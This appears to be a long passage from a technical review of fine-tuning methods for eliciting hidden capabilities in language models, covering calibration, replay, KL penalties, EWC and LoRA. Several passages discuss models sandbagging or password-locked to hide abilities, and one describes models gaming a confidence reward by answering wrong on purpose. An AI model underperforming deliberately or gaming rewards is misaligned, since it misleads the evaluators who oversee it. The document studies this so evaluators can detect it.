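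Part of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) after RL comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model is 95% confident in every answer and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, its ECE falls from 25 to 15 points, although its confidence hasn't changed. Yaldiz and colleagues found that nearly all of the RL-trained model's answers still had confidence close to 100%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw overconfidence grow while the ECE fell in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Over five sets of problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points. But in the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, the gap grew from 31.2 to 36.2 points. The AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so confidence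 also became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

Most assistants have already been through RL, so much of this overconfidence is present before an evaluator fine-tunes them. Only the additional loss of calibration from fine-tuning counts as forgetting, so the evaluator also needs to measure the starting model's calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can add a reward for accurate confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states its confidence c along with its answer, and the reward is

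z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward is highest when c equals p, and it is then p². Since p² increases with p, the model still gains by answering as well as it can.

If the penalty is doubled relative to the correctness reward, the best average reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues observed this in Qwen 2.5 3B on a set of questions with some of the source material removed. On the hard questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a plain right-or-wrong reward and 20.3% with the original penalty, but only 9.6% with the doubled penalty. With no reward for correctness, accuracy fell almost to zero. Models in their experiments sometimes answered "Unknown"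 with zero confidence, which an evaluator using such a reward could easily mistake for a lack of ability.

Studies disagree on whether the original version reduces accuracy. Tan and colleagues found mostly small differences. Ma and colleagues report larger losses on some competition problems and argue that the two parts of the reward conflict. They therefore reward the reasoning only for being right and the stated confidence only for being accurate. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right.

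Over the five sets of mathematics problems, their method reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.8 points, and the combined reward reached 56.5% with an ECE of 13.9 points. A model that was trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and also had to state its confidence reached 57.4% accuracy, but its ECE was 37.2 points. Both methods were far better calibrated than ordinary RL, and the combined reward lowered average accuracy by only about a point compared with that model.

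RL can still have trouble teaching a model to express low confidence if the model rarely does so already. Wang and colleagues found that three models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to a set of mathematics problems, which leaves RL few chances to reward low confidence. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly lowered its confidence in all its answers instead of learning which ones were more likely to be wrong. However, Ma and colleagues did see a better AUROC with the same reward.

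To correct it, Wang and colleagues added a round of SFT before RL. The model answered each training question 50 times. Its target confidence for each answer was halfway between its success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. For a question it got right 60% of the time, the targets were 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, which average 60% across all its answers. They balanced the data so that the model saw low, medium and high targets equally often, and trained it on the reasoning only from correct answers. Across 16 sets of questions and five RL methods, this improved calibration and the ranking of answers, with similar accuracy.

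### When overconfidence lowers a capability score

Overconfidence matters when a model has to decide whether to check its work, decline to answer or stop. It doesn't affect the score on an exam where the model answers every question once. A model that is overconfident in a bug fix may submit the program without running the tests, and one that can't recognize an unanswerable question will make up an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning training significantly reduced how often models declined to answer when they should have, even where it improved accuracy on answerable questions.

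Suppose a model answers 100 problems and checks its work only when its confidence is below 80%. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. It checks the 40 less confident answers, corrects 12 of the 16 mistakes among them, and finishes with 90 right answers.

Fine-tuning then raises the model's confidence from 90% to 97% in the first group and from 60% to 85% in the second, but changes nothing else. Its confidence in every answer is now above 80%, so it stops checking, and its score falls 12 points to 78 even though it knows just as much and can still correct its mistakes.

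Xie and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect, of about 7 points. They had a program look up background documents for a trivia question whenever Qwen3-4B's confidence was below a threshold. The original model's confidence was nearly always very high or very low, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31%. After SFT improved the model's calibration, the same change increased that share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

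With the threshold at 70%, the original model reached an accuracy of about 64% and the better-calibrated one about 71%. The better-calibrated model gained more because the program looked up documents for 58% of its questions, compared with 29% for the original. Without any lookups, it scored 52.5%, slightly below the original's 54.2%. More lookups use more resources, so the higher accuracy is an advantage only if the evaluation allows for them.

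### What rescaling can repair

Evaluators can also correct a model's confidence after training without changing its weights. A common method is temperature scaling. Before a model chooses among options, it gives each one a score z, and its confidence in option i is

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the options. The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities less extreme, and the evaluator picks the value that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers. With two options and T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81% and one of 99% becomes 91%. The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

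Rescaling works well if the model still ranks its answers correctly. In the example with 100 problems, an evaluator could use questions with known answers to find that answers given with 97% confidence are right 90% of the time, and those given with 85% confidence are right 60% of the time. If a separate program used these corrected figures to decide which answers to send back for checking, it would again pick the right 40, and the score would return to 90.

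Rescaling can't restore a ranking that training has destroyed. Suppose fine-tuning had instead made the model 95% confident in all 100 answers. The evaluator could rescale this to 78%, which gives an ECE of zero, but the program would then send back every answer. That would catch more mistakes but take 100 checks instead of 40. If there were time for only 40, the program would have to choose answers at random, and about 9 of the 22 mistakes would be among them. If checking again corrected three quarters of those, the final score would be about 85 instead of 90.

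More elaborate corrections also need a usable signal. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict from an answer's token probabilities whether the answer was right. After ordinary RL, the network's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 27.1 points, slightly worse than the 24.8 points from using the probabilities directly, though a better predictor might improve on this.

The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it, because a model can be more overconfident on hard problems than on easy ones. After Wang and colleagues trained their model with the combined reward, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. A correction fitted on the easier set would have left most of the overconfidence on the harder set.

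Rescaling an agent's confidence afterward also can't change decisions it made while reasoning, such as not running the tests. To recover the lost points, the evaluator has to rerun the task with a prompt that requires checking or a program that enforces it, or train the model differently.

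## Mixing general data into the training set

Replay mixes general examples into the fine-tuning data so that the model keeps training on abilities it might otherwise lose. An evaluator who uses replay has to decide how many general examples to add, where to get them and what they should contain.

### How replay changes the objective

The evaluator first chooses a replay fraction, p. Each time the training program needs an example, it draws a general one with probability p and a target one otherwise. The average loss is then

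L_mix = (1 − p) · L_target + p · L_general,

so replay adds the general loss to the objective with weight p. Without replay, an update can make general text far less probable at no cost, as long as it improves the target answers. With replay, the same update also raises part of the loss.

If some set of weights suits both tasks, as in the two-weight network described earlier, a very small p only slows training. Otherwise, p determines the compromise between the tasks. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that replay shifts the point where training converges, and that a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge with only 10% replay.

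### How much forgetting 1% prevents

The most systematic measurements come from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned each model separately on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, computer code and arXiv papers, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens. Pretraining data made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning mix, for 1,500 runs in all. From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen text of the target kind and measured how far its loss on the pretraining data had risen.

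This formula fits their results:

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E.

L₀ and L are the losses on pretraining data before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of target tokens available, and N is the number of parameters. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting therefore grows with the amount of target data and shrinks with the size of the model. Since 1 + B·p multiplies N, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger.

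For the arXiv papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. A replay fraction of 1% makes 1 + B·p equal to 6.44, so it protects the model as much as having 6.44 times as many parameters. This divides the middle term of the formula by 6.44^0.74, or about 4. The same replay fraction divides that term by about 2 for Wikipedia text, and by about 28 for a set of mathematics exercises that looked very different from the pretraining data.

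The paper's abstract describes 1% replay as enough to prevent forgetting, but its conclusion makes the more cautious claim that 1% helps mitigate it. The formula supports the cautious claim. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, it predicts that the loss rises by 0.68 without replay and by 0.22 with 1% replay. This means the probability of the correct token falls by about 20% on average instead of about half, so there is much less forgetting, but still a noticeable amount.

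Part of the remaining forgetting is the constant E, which is 0.06 for the arXiv papers and doesn't depend on p. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. With the largest model and only 300,000 tokens, E accounts for nearly all of the predicted forgetting, so 1% replay reduces the total only from about 0.072 to 0.063. The formula's average error is about 0.5% of the whole loss, so a difference this small is uncertain. Still, these figures suggest that an evaluator with a large model and little data may gain more from a lower learning rate than from replay.

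Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found that a much larger replay fraction worked best in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They trained OLMo-2 7B on a billion tokens of mathematics and web text in different proportions. About 60% web text gave the best balance between improving on GSM8K and keeping the model's MMLU score. For the mathematics score alone, little web text and a high learning rate worked better.

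Kalra and colleagues also found a way to estimate a suitable fraction of web text before training, with little compute. They computed the update that a given mixture would produce, then checked how large a step the model could take in that direction before its loss on each test set rose. Even a small step raised the loss on web text when the mixture was mostly mathematics, while the losses on mathematics and MMLU limited the step size when it was nearly all web text. The mixture that allowed the largest step without raising any of these losses was about 70% web text, close to the 60% that worked best in training. The 60% and 1% figures differ partly because the studies had different aims. Bethune and colleagues asked how much replay removes most of the increase in loss, whereas Kalra and colleagues looked for the best combination of two test scores after a much longer run.

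Replay at an earlier stage of training may not protect a model from forgetting during later fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in models with 1 billion parameters, earlier replay of 1% or 10% had little effect on the trade-off between later fine-tuning and retention. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved that trade-off. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a developer's use of replay will limit forgetting when the evaluator fine-tunes the model.

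### Gains on the target task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can raise the target score, even though it takes up training steps that could have gone to the target task. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They kept the total number of steps fixed by shortening pretraining whenever they added replay.

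Kotha and Liang measured the benefit as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. The best replay fraction for each domain gave a data efficiency of 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. The smallest fraction they tried was 25%, so these best fractions were all far above 1%.

Replay also helped larger models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on demonstrations of web navigation, had an accuracy of 32.86%. Adding general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%, which was better than adding demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. Replaying web text while training Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%.

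Kotha and Liang offer two tentative explanations for why replay helps. The loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may make this jump smaller or give the model more time to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting, in which the model learns accidental features of a small dataset. They illustrated this with a linear model with 400 weights. When there were fewer target examples than weights, the model fitted the noise in the examples and could do worse than guessing. Mixing in earlier data reduced the error, but a well-chosen penalty on the size of the weights reduced it more, so replay is not the best way to prevent overfitting, at least in this simple case. In the language models, the closest equivalent to that penalty helped very little.

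Replay may improve performance on the target task less when the goal is elicitation. It helped most when the target data had been rare in pretraining. When the model had already seen three quarters of that data in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. A latent capability is one the starting model already has, so its pretraining data probably contained a fair amount of relevant material. But a handful of demonstrations is very easy to overfit, and replay might reduce that overfitting.

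### Replay without the original data

Evaluators outside the company that built a model rarely have its training data, but they can use the model to generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave the starting model only the token that marks the beginning of a text and had it generate the rest. Even Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an assistant model, produced text that looked like pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial or the first lines of a program.

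SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence. When the starting model wrote the training text, that divergence is KL(starting ‖ trained), so ordinary training on the text keeps the model close to its starting point. Marek and colleagues also tried a direct KL penalty, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the one in the text. On text the starting model wrote, the penalty has the same average effect as ordinary training but is less noisy.

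Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested it on science and general-knowledge questions. With the KL penalty, replaying either self-generated text or pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3, almost completely eliminated forgetting. But when they used the ordinary next-token loss on the OLMo data, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text as well as Verilog. An evaluator who substitutes a public dataset for the model's original training data runs the same risk.

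Mixing in text that a model wrote without a prompt can preserve its other abilities better than mixing in a portion of its real pretraining data. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) found this in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions, and mixing in its unprompted text preserved its mathematical reasoning better than using LoRA did.

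Replay has less effect when a model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could learn more Spanish only by losing some of its English. The same model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Most of their models had no more than 46 million parameters. Elicitation should rarely run into this capacity limit. They cite estimates that a model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 2 billion bits for a model with a billion parameters. A hundred demonstrations of 500 tokens each contain only half a million bits, even at a generous 10 bits per token.

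### How much replay a few demonstrations need

Small replay fractions make little sense when there are few demonstrations. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on a single demonstration for 64 passes, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging contest. With p at 1%, the run would include 0.65 general examples on average, and about half of these runs would include none. The evaluator would do better to set the number of general examples directly, for example by pairing each pass through the demonstration with a new general example. This doubles the training, but the run is so short that the extra compute hardly matters.

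The general examples should also be varied. Bethune and colleagues limited the pretraining text available for replay and found that long runs overfitted to it because they repeated the same passages many times. Short runs needed very little text, which is convenient for elicitation.

In the most direct test of replay in an elicitation experiment, Taylor and colleagues trained models not to refuse and found that replay made no noticeable difference. A different mixture might have worked better.

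### Choosing what to replay

The starting model in an elicitation experiment is usually an assistant, and web text gives it no practice at following instructions. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) compared several kinds of replay on three assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each on 9,600 short questions and answers that taught it new facts, and on an equal number of general examples. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points. The drop covers five general tests, and a gain on one doesn't offset a loss on another.

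| General examples | Training method for them | Drop on general tests | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | KL penalty | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Instructions with the dataset's answers | Next-token loss | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Instructions with the model's own answers | Next-token loss | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Instructions with the model's own answers | KL penalty | 2.4 | 15.5 |

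With the KL penalty, replacing unprompted text with answers to instructions reduced the drop from 9.2 to 2.4 points. With the next-token loss, replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own reduced the drop from 7.5 to 3.1 points. The model learned roughly the same number of new facts in every case. Shi and colleagues gave the general examples a quarter of the weight of the target examples, which corresponds to p = 20% in the formula for L_mix.

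These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Marek and colleagues, who almost eliminated forgetting with unprompted text, because the two groups tested different abilities. Without replay, the models in Shi and colleagues' study lost 45 points on IFEval, and their typical response to its prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. Their MMLU scores, which the researchers computed from the probabilities of the four options, hardly changed. Marek and colleagues tested only knowledge and commonsense questions, so they might not have noticed a loss of instruction following.

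The short answers in the training data probably caused much of this damage, and longer demonstrations might do less. But *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a similar drop after Qwen3-8B was trained on the company's internal documents. The company had Qwen3-8B write new answers to prompts from a public chat dataset, and training on these preserved the model's chat abilities better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. According to Yiran's notes on the experiment, the IFEval score fell from 85% to 45% after training on documents alone, but only to 79% when documents made up 70% of the mixture. The score on questions about the documents was lower with the chat data mixed in, at 36% compared with 43%.

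Shi and colleagues drew their general instructions from areas similar to those they tested, including mathematics, code and instruction following. They didn't test whether replay protects abilities that the replay data doesn't cover, such as working with very long texts. An evaluator should therefore choose replay data to match what the target test requires. If the model has to use software tools, the replay data should include examples of successful tool use on unrelated tasks. A reasoning model needs examples with complete reasoning, since Twist and colleagues showed that demonstrations without it can make a model stop partway through its reasoning.

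*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, a model whose post-training data is public. The developers mixed in synthetic conversations, reasoning generated by the unmodified model, and part of the original post-training data.

### Replay that teaches the tested skill

General data may contain worked examples of the skill the evaluator wants to test. A broad instruction dataset usually includes mathematics and programming, for example, so a model could learn something about either from the replay data. The evaluator might then credit the starting model with an ability it didn't have.

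This hazard follows from how training works, but none of these replay studies measured its size in an elicitation test. It is also hard to rule out. In Kotha and Liang's web-navigation experiment, accuracy rose when they added general instructions, but we can't tell from the rise alone whether replay prevented overfitting or taught the model something useful.

Researchers can check whether the replay data teaches the target skill by training a copy of the starting model on that data alone. If the copy's score on the target test doesn't change, the replay data probably isn't teaching the skill by itself. A higher score is harder to interpret, because general instructions could also elicit an ability the model already had.

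Replay answers written by the starting model largely avoid this problem, because they contain little that the model didn't already know. The evaluator shouldn't keep only the correct answers, though, because that selection adds information about which answers are right.

### Replay that preserves underperformance

If the starting model is underperforming, training on its own answers would reinforce the weak behavior that the demonstrations are supposed to remove. This would happen, for example, if an evaluator replayed the default answers of a password-locked model like those of Greenblatt and colleagues.

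Suppose a model's usual answers to a type of question are right 20% of the time, and answers in the style of the demonstrations would be right 90% of the time. Next-token training pushes the model to produce each kind of answer as often as it appears in the data. If a fifth of the training answers to these questions are the model's usual ones, a model that fits the data perfectly scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. If half are, it scores 55%. Retention tests would not detect the problem, because the model has kept all its earlier abilities.

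The closest measured evidence comes from Bansal and Sanghavi, who found that replaying the model's own answers to the fine-tuning prompts worked poorly. They explain that the replayed answers and the fine-tuning answers push the model in different directions for the same input. Their models were not hiding any abilities, however, so the experiment shows that this conflict can occur but doesn't show that replay preserves sandbagging.

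Weak answers to *different* prompts might also do harm, but so far this is only an inference. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a model's programming ability also unlocked its mathematics. If an evaluator demonstrated programming while replaying the model's weak answers to mathematics problems, the model might learn to do well only on programming. That would matter whenever the demonstrations are narrower than the test. But extra training on weak answers alone did not strengthen the locks in their experiments, so the effect may be small.

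The evaluator can reduce the risk by leaving out prompts that resemble the target test. This would be fairly easy for a model like Oak in Taylor and colleagues' contest, which underperformed only on tasks with tools. It would be much harder for Cedar, which underperformed on so many kinds of task that its answers to almost any difficult question could be weak. For such a model, the evaluator could replay only simple requests, such as rewriting a paragraph in a given format, or use answers from another source. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, using answers from another source left a drop of 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 when using the model's own, but the larger drop may be acceptable if the model's own answers can't be trusted.

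Running the same elicitation with and without replay also helps. If replaying the model's own answers improves retention test scores but lowers the target score, the answers may be preserving the underperformance. They may also just have slowed the training, so the evaluator should continue the run with replay until its target score stops rising before comparing the two.

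## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Another way to limit forgetting is to restrict how far fine-tuning can move the model. The evaluator can add a penalty to the training loss,

L = L_target + λ · (distance from the starting model),

where λ sets its strength. Alternatively, the evaluator can limit which changes training can make, or move the weights partway back afterward.

In elicitation, a penalty on change limits forgetting but also limits the behavior change the evaluator wants. If the penalty is too strong, the model keeps its old abilities but still appears to lack the hidden one.

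### Penalizing changes to the weights

The simplest distance is the squared change in the weights:

L = L_target + λ · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ⁰ is its starting value. This penalty needs no data and very little computation, only a stored copy of the starting weights. However, it treats all weights as equally important.

In the two-weight network described earlier, both weights start at 1, the old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the new task is to output 3 for (1, 0). With a squared-error loss and a penalty strength of λ = 1, training stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new answer is then 2 instead of the correct 3, and the old answer has risen from 2 to 3, compared with 4 without the penalty. The penalty has halved both the forgetting and the learning, even though w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would satisfy both tasks.

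The trade-off between forgetting and learning can be better in a large network. When Han and colleagues taught OLMo-2-1B Korean with 1% replay, a penalty with λ = 10 prevented 42% of the forgetting and reduced learning by 3%. With λ = 1, it prevented only 6% of the forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own penalty:

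L = L_target + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on old data are to weight i. To estimate it, the evaluator runs the starting model on old examples, computes how fast the log-probability of each answer changes with weight i, and averages the squares of these rates. Weights that hardly affect the old answers can then change freely.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the formula comes from treating what a model learned from old data as a probability distribution over its weights. EWC approximates that distribution with a bell curve centered on the starting weights, and the Fisher information describes how narrow the curve is. A full description needs a number for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion numbers for a model with 8 billion weights, so EWC usually keeps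 just one per weight. With this shortcut, EWC does no better than the plain penalty in the two-weight network, because both weights affect the old answer equally and so have the same F.

EWC also needs old data, which is why Han and colleagues left it out of their comparison. A public dataset can stand in for the old data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used MMLU questions to estimate which weights mattered. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applied a similar penalty to LoRA and reports less forgetting when the stand-in data was broader. An evaluator who uses stand-in data should test retention on different questions, because otherwise the test will mostly cover what the penalty was protecting.

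Even with suitable data, the importance estimates can be wrong. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) found that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights because the gradients it relies on vanish. If the starting model gives an answer with nearly 100% probability, a small change in any weight hardly affects that probability, so F is close to zero, and the answers the model is most confident in may get the least protection.

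### Penalizing changes to the answers

The penalty can instead apply to the model's answers, as β · KL(trained ‖ starting), computed on the training prompts. This requires running a frozen copy of the starting model alongside the trained one. Since a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the extra forward pass adds roughly a third to the computation of each training step. LoRA doesn't require a second copy in memory, because switching off the added matrices gives the starting model.

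For elicitation, this penalty has an effect that can be calculated exactly. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the starting model is right with probability p₀ on every question. The cheapest way to raise this to p is to scale up all the right answers by one factor and scale down all the wrong ones by another. RL with the penalty then maximizes

p − β · [ p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ].

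Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = e^(1/β) · p₀/(1 − p₀).

This is the ideal model for RL described earlier, written in terms of odds. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) and no more. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Starting accuracy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 2% | 13% | 75% | 99.8% |
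| 20% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Raising a model's accuracy from 2% to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). With β at 0.5, the penalty is 1.6, but the reward rises by only 0.88, so the best policy under the penalty reaches just 13% accuracy and leaves most of the capability hidden. An evaluator who saw that accuracy alongside excellent results on the retention test could easily conclude that careful training had found very little.

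The penalty also distorts comparisons between models. With β at 0.2, a model that starts at 20% accuracy reaches 97%, while one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 13%, even if both could be right every time. The same penalty therefore leads to a larger underestimate when a capability is better hidden.

Evaluators can check whether the penalty is holding the score down by repeating the run with a smaller β. A sharp rise in the score means that it was. If the score stays the same, something else is limiting it, perhaps the model's real ability or a failure to find any right answers to reward during training.

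The penalty restrains SFT less than RL because the SFT loss, −log p, grows without limit as the probability p of the demonstrated behavior approaches zero. If the demonstrations are always right and we again consider only whether an answer is right or wrong, a model that starts at 2% accuracy with β = 0.5 can reach about 51% with SFT, compared with 13% with RL. Even 51% is far too low for a model that could reach 100%.

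A move of 3.2 nats can be small for a long answer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examined 48 ways of fine-tuning a Mistral model, varying the dataset, the learning rate and whether LoRA was used. Most moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and its helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. Spread over an answer of 100 tokens, 3.2 nats is about 0.03 per token. Eliciting a capability in long answers may therefore require much less movement than ruining a model does. For a multiple-choice answer, however, the whole 3.2 nats falls on one token.

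A penalty on the target prompts can fail to protect other abilities. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, added one to SFT of Qwen3-8B on questions about company finances. Without the penalty, the model scored 73.4% on the finance questions, and its average on five general tests fell from 78.0% to 23.6%. With the strongest penalty they tried, 0.1, it scored 66.0% on finance, below the starting model's score of about 70%, and its general average fell further, to 10.6%. On science questions, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the target score from 81.7% to 75.9% and changed the general average by less than two points.

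One likely reason is that the penalty compared the two models only on the text of the demonstrations, so it did not directly limit how the model answered programming questions or followed unrelated instructions. Whether staying close on the target task protects other abilities seems to depend on the task. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task reliably predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* also found a moderate relationship on one dataset, but on another, a larger divergence often came with less forgetting of instruction following. That result rests on only six training runs per combination of model and dataset.

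The penalty may not matter much for retention in RL either. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty did not increase forgetting, although training became unstable in the later tasks.

### Penalizing changes on unrelated text

If the penalty applies to general text instead of the target prompts, it no longer directly opposes the wanted change. The model can answer the target questions completely differently without being penalized, as long as its predictions on the general text stay the same. In the two-weight network, penalizing any change in the old answer leads training to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which satisfies both tasks whatever the strength of the penalty.

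As described earlier, Marek and colleagues almost eliminated forgetting this way when they taught a model Verilog. The strength of the penalty can still matter in a real network, where the two goals share weights and the run has a limited length. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines LoRA, replay and a KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the models forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less than with ordinary fine-tuning. With 0.001, they learned slightly more and forgot much less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

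Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, fine-tuned language models to find out what they knew, as elicitation does. They trained the models on active sentences containing a made-up verb, "blorked", while penalizing changes in the models' predictions on unrelated text from Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then tested whether the models could use the verb in the passive. The models succeeded only when the surrounding nouns suggested a familiar meaning, as when people blork drinks. This success helps in interpreting the failures because it shows that the penalty didn't simply prevent the models from generalizing. An elicitation study could include a similar control, such as a test of a skill the starting model is known to have.

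A penalty on general text protects only the abilities that the text exercises, and it can shift the damage to others. Before training, the two-weight network outputs 1 for the input (0, 1). Ordinary fine-tuning preserves that output because it changes only w₁. With the penalty, w₂ falls to −1, which keeps the output for (1, 1) correct but changes the output for (0, 1) to −1. A language model can avoid such side effects far more easily, but which text the penalty uses still matters. In Shi and colleagues' replay experiment, a KL penalty on text that the model wrote without a prompt protected general abilities much less well than one on its answers to instructions.

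The penalty also does not protect the model's behavior on the target prompts. In the three-factor example, fine-tuning made the model less likely to format its answers correctly on the test questions. Keeping its predictions on encyclopedia articles unchanged would do little to prevent that. As with replay, an evaluator could add simple tasks that require the same format.

### Limiting what training can change

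LoRA limits training by allowing only low-rank changes to the weight matrices, instead of adding a penalty. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that it learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out that this comparison used only one learning rate for each method, the one that was best for learning. The newer paper also tried lower rates, and always found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

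Results from Han and colleagues show that the comparison can depend heavily on this choice. All three rows are for Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on the same amount of Korean text. Learning is the fall in loss on Korean, and forgetting is the rise in loss on old text.

| Training | Learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.233 | 0.121 |
| Full fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 0.376 | 0.629 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 0.319 | 0.137 |

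Compared with the second row, LoRA prevents 81% of the forgetting but loses 38% of the learning. Compared with the third row, it prevents only 12% of the forgetting and still loses 27% of the learning. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate therefore provides much of LoRA's apparent advantage.

LoRA limits forgetting partly because it leaves the model's output layer frozen by default. When Han and colleagues let LoRA change that layer at the same learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold. An evaluator using LoRA should check which layers it changes.

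Results for smaller text-classification models are similar. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning over a series of tasks, but full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% compared with 59.5%).

LoRA does not guarantee that a model retains its other abilities. Olmo lost 55 points on school mathematics when Twist and colleagues trained it with LoRA. Tang and colleagues, who developed HyperRepair, used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B to classify short voice commands. Its scores on three tests of written mathematics and programming fell from between 39% and 64% to below 2%.

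Learning less with LoRA may not matter much in elicitation, since the model already has the skill. As described earlier, training a few dozen parameters can sometimes recover much of a hidden ability, so a low-rank change should usually be enough. LoRA also doesn't penalize any particular answer, so it shouldn't hold down the target score the way a KL penalty on target prompts does.

Chavan and colleagues limit the direction of each change instead. Their method, subspace tuning, uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into separate directions ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. If the columns of U and V are the strongest output and input directions, the method replaces each update ΔW with

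(I − UUᵀ) · ΔW · (I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. This removes every part of the update that involves a protected direction. They usually protected the strongest 99%, leaving training only the weakest 1%.

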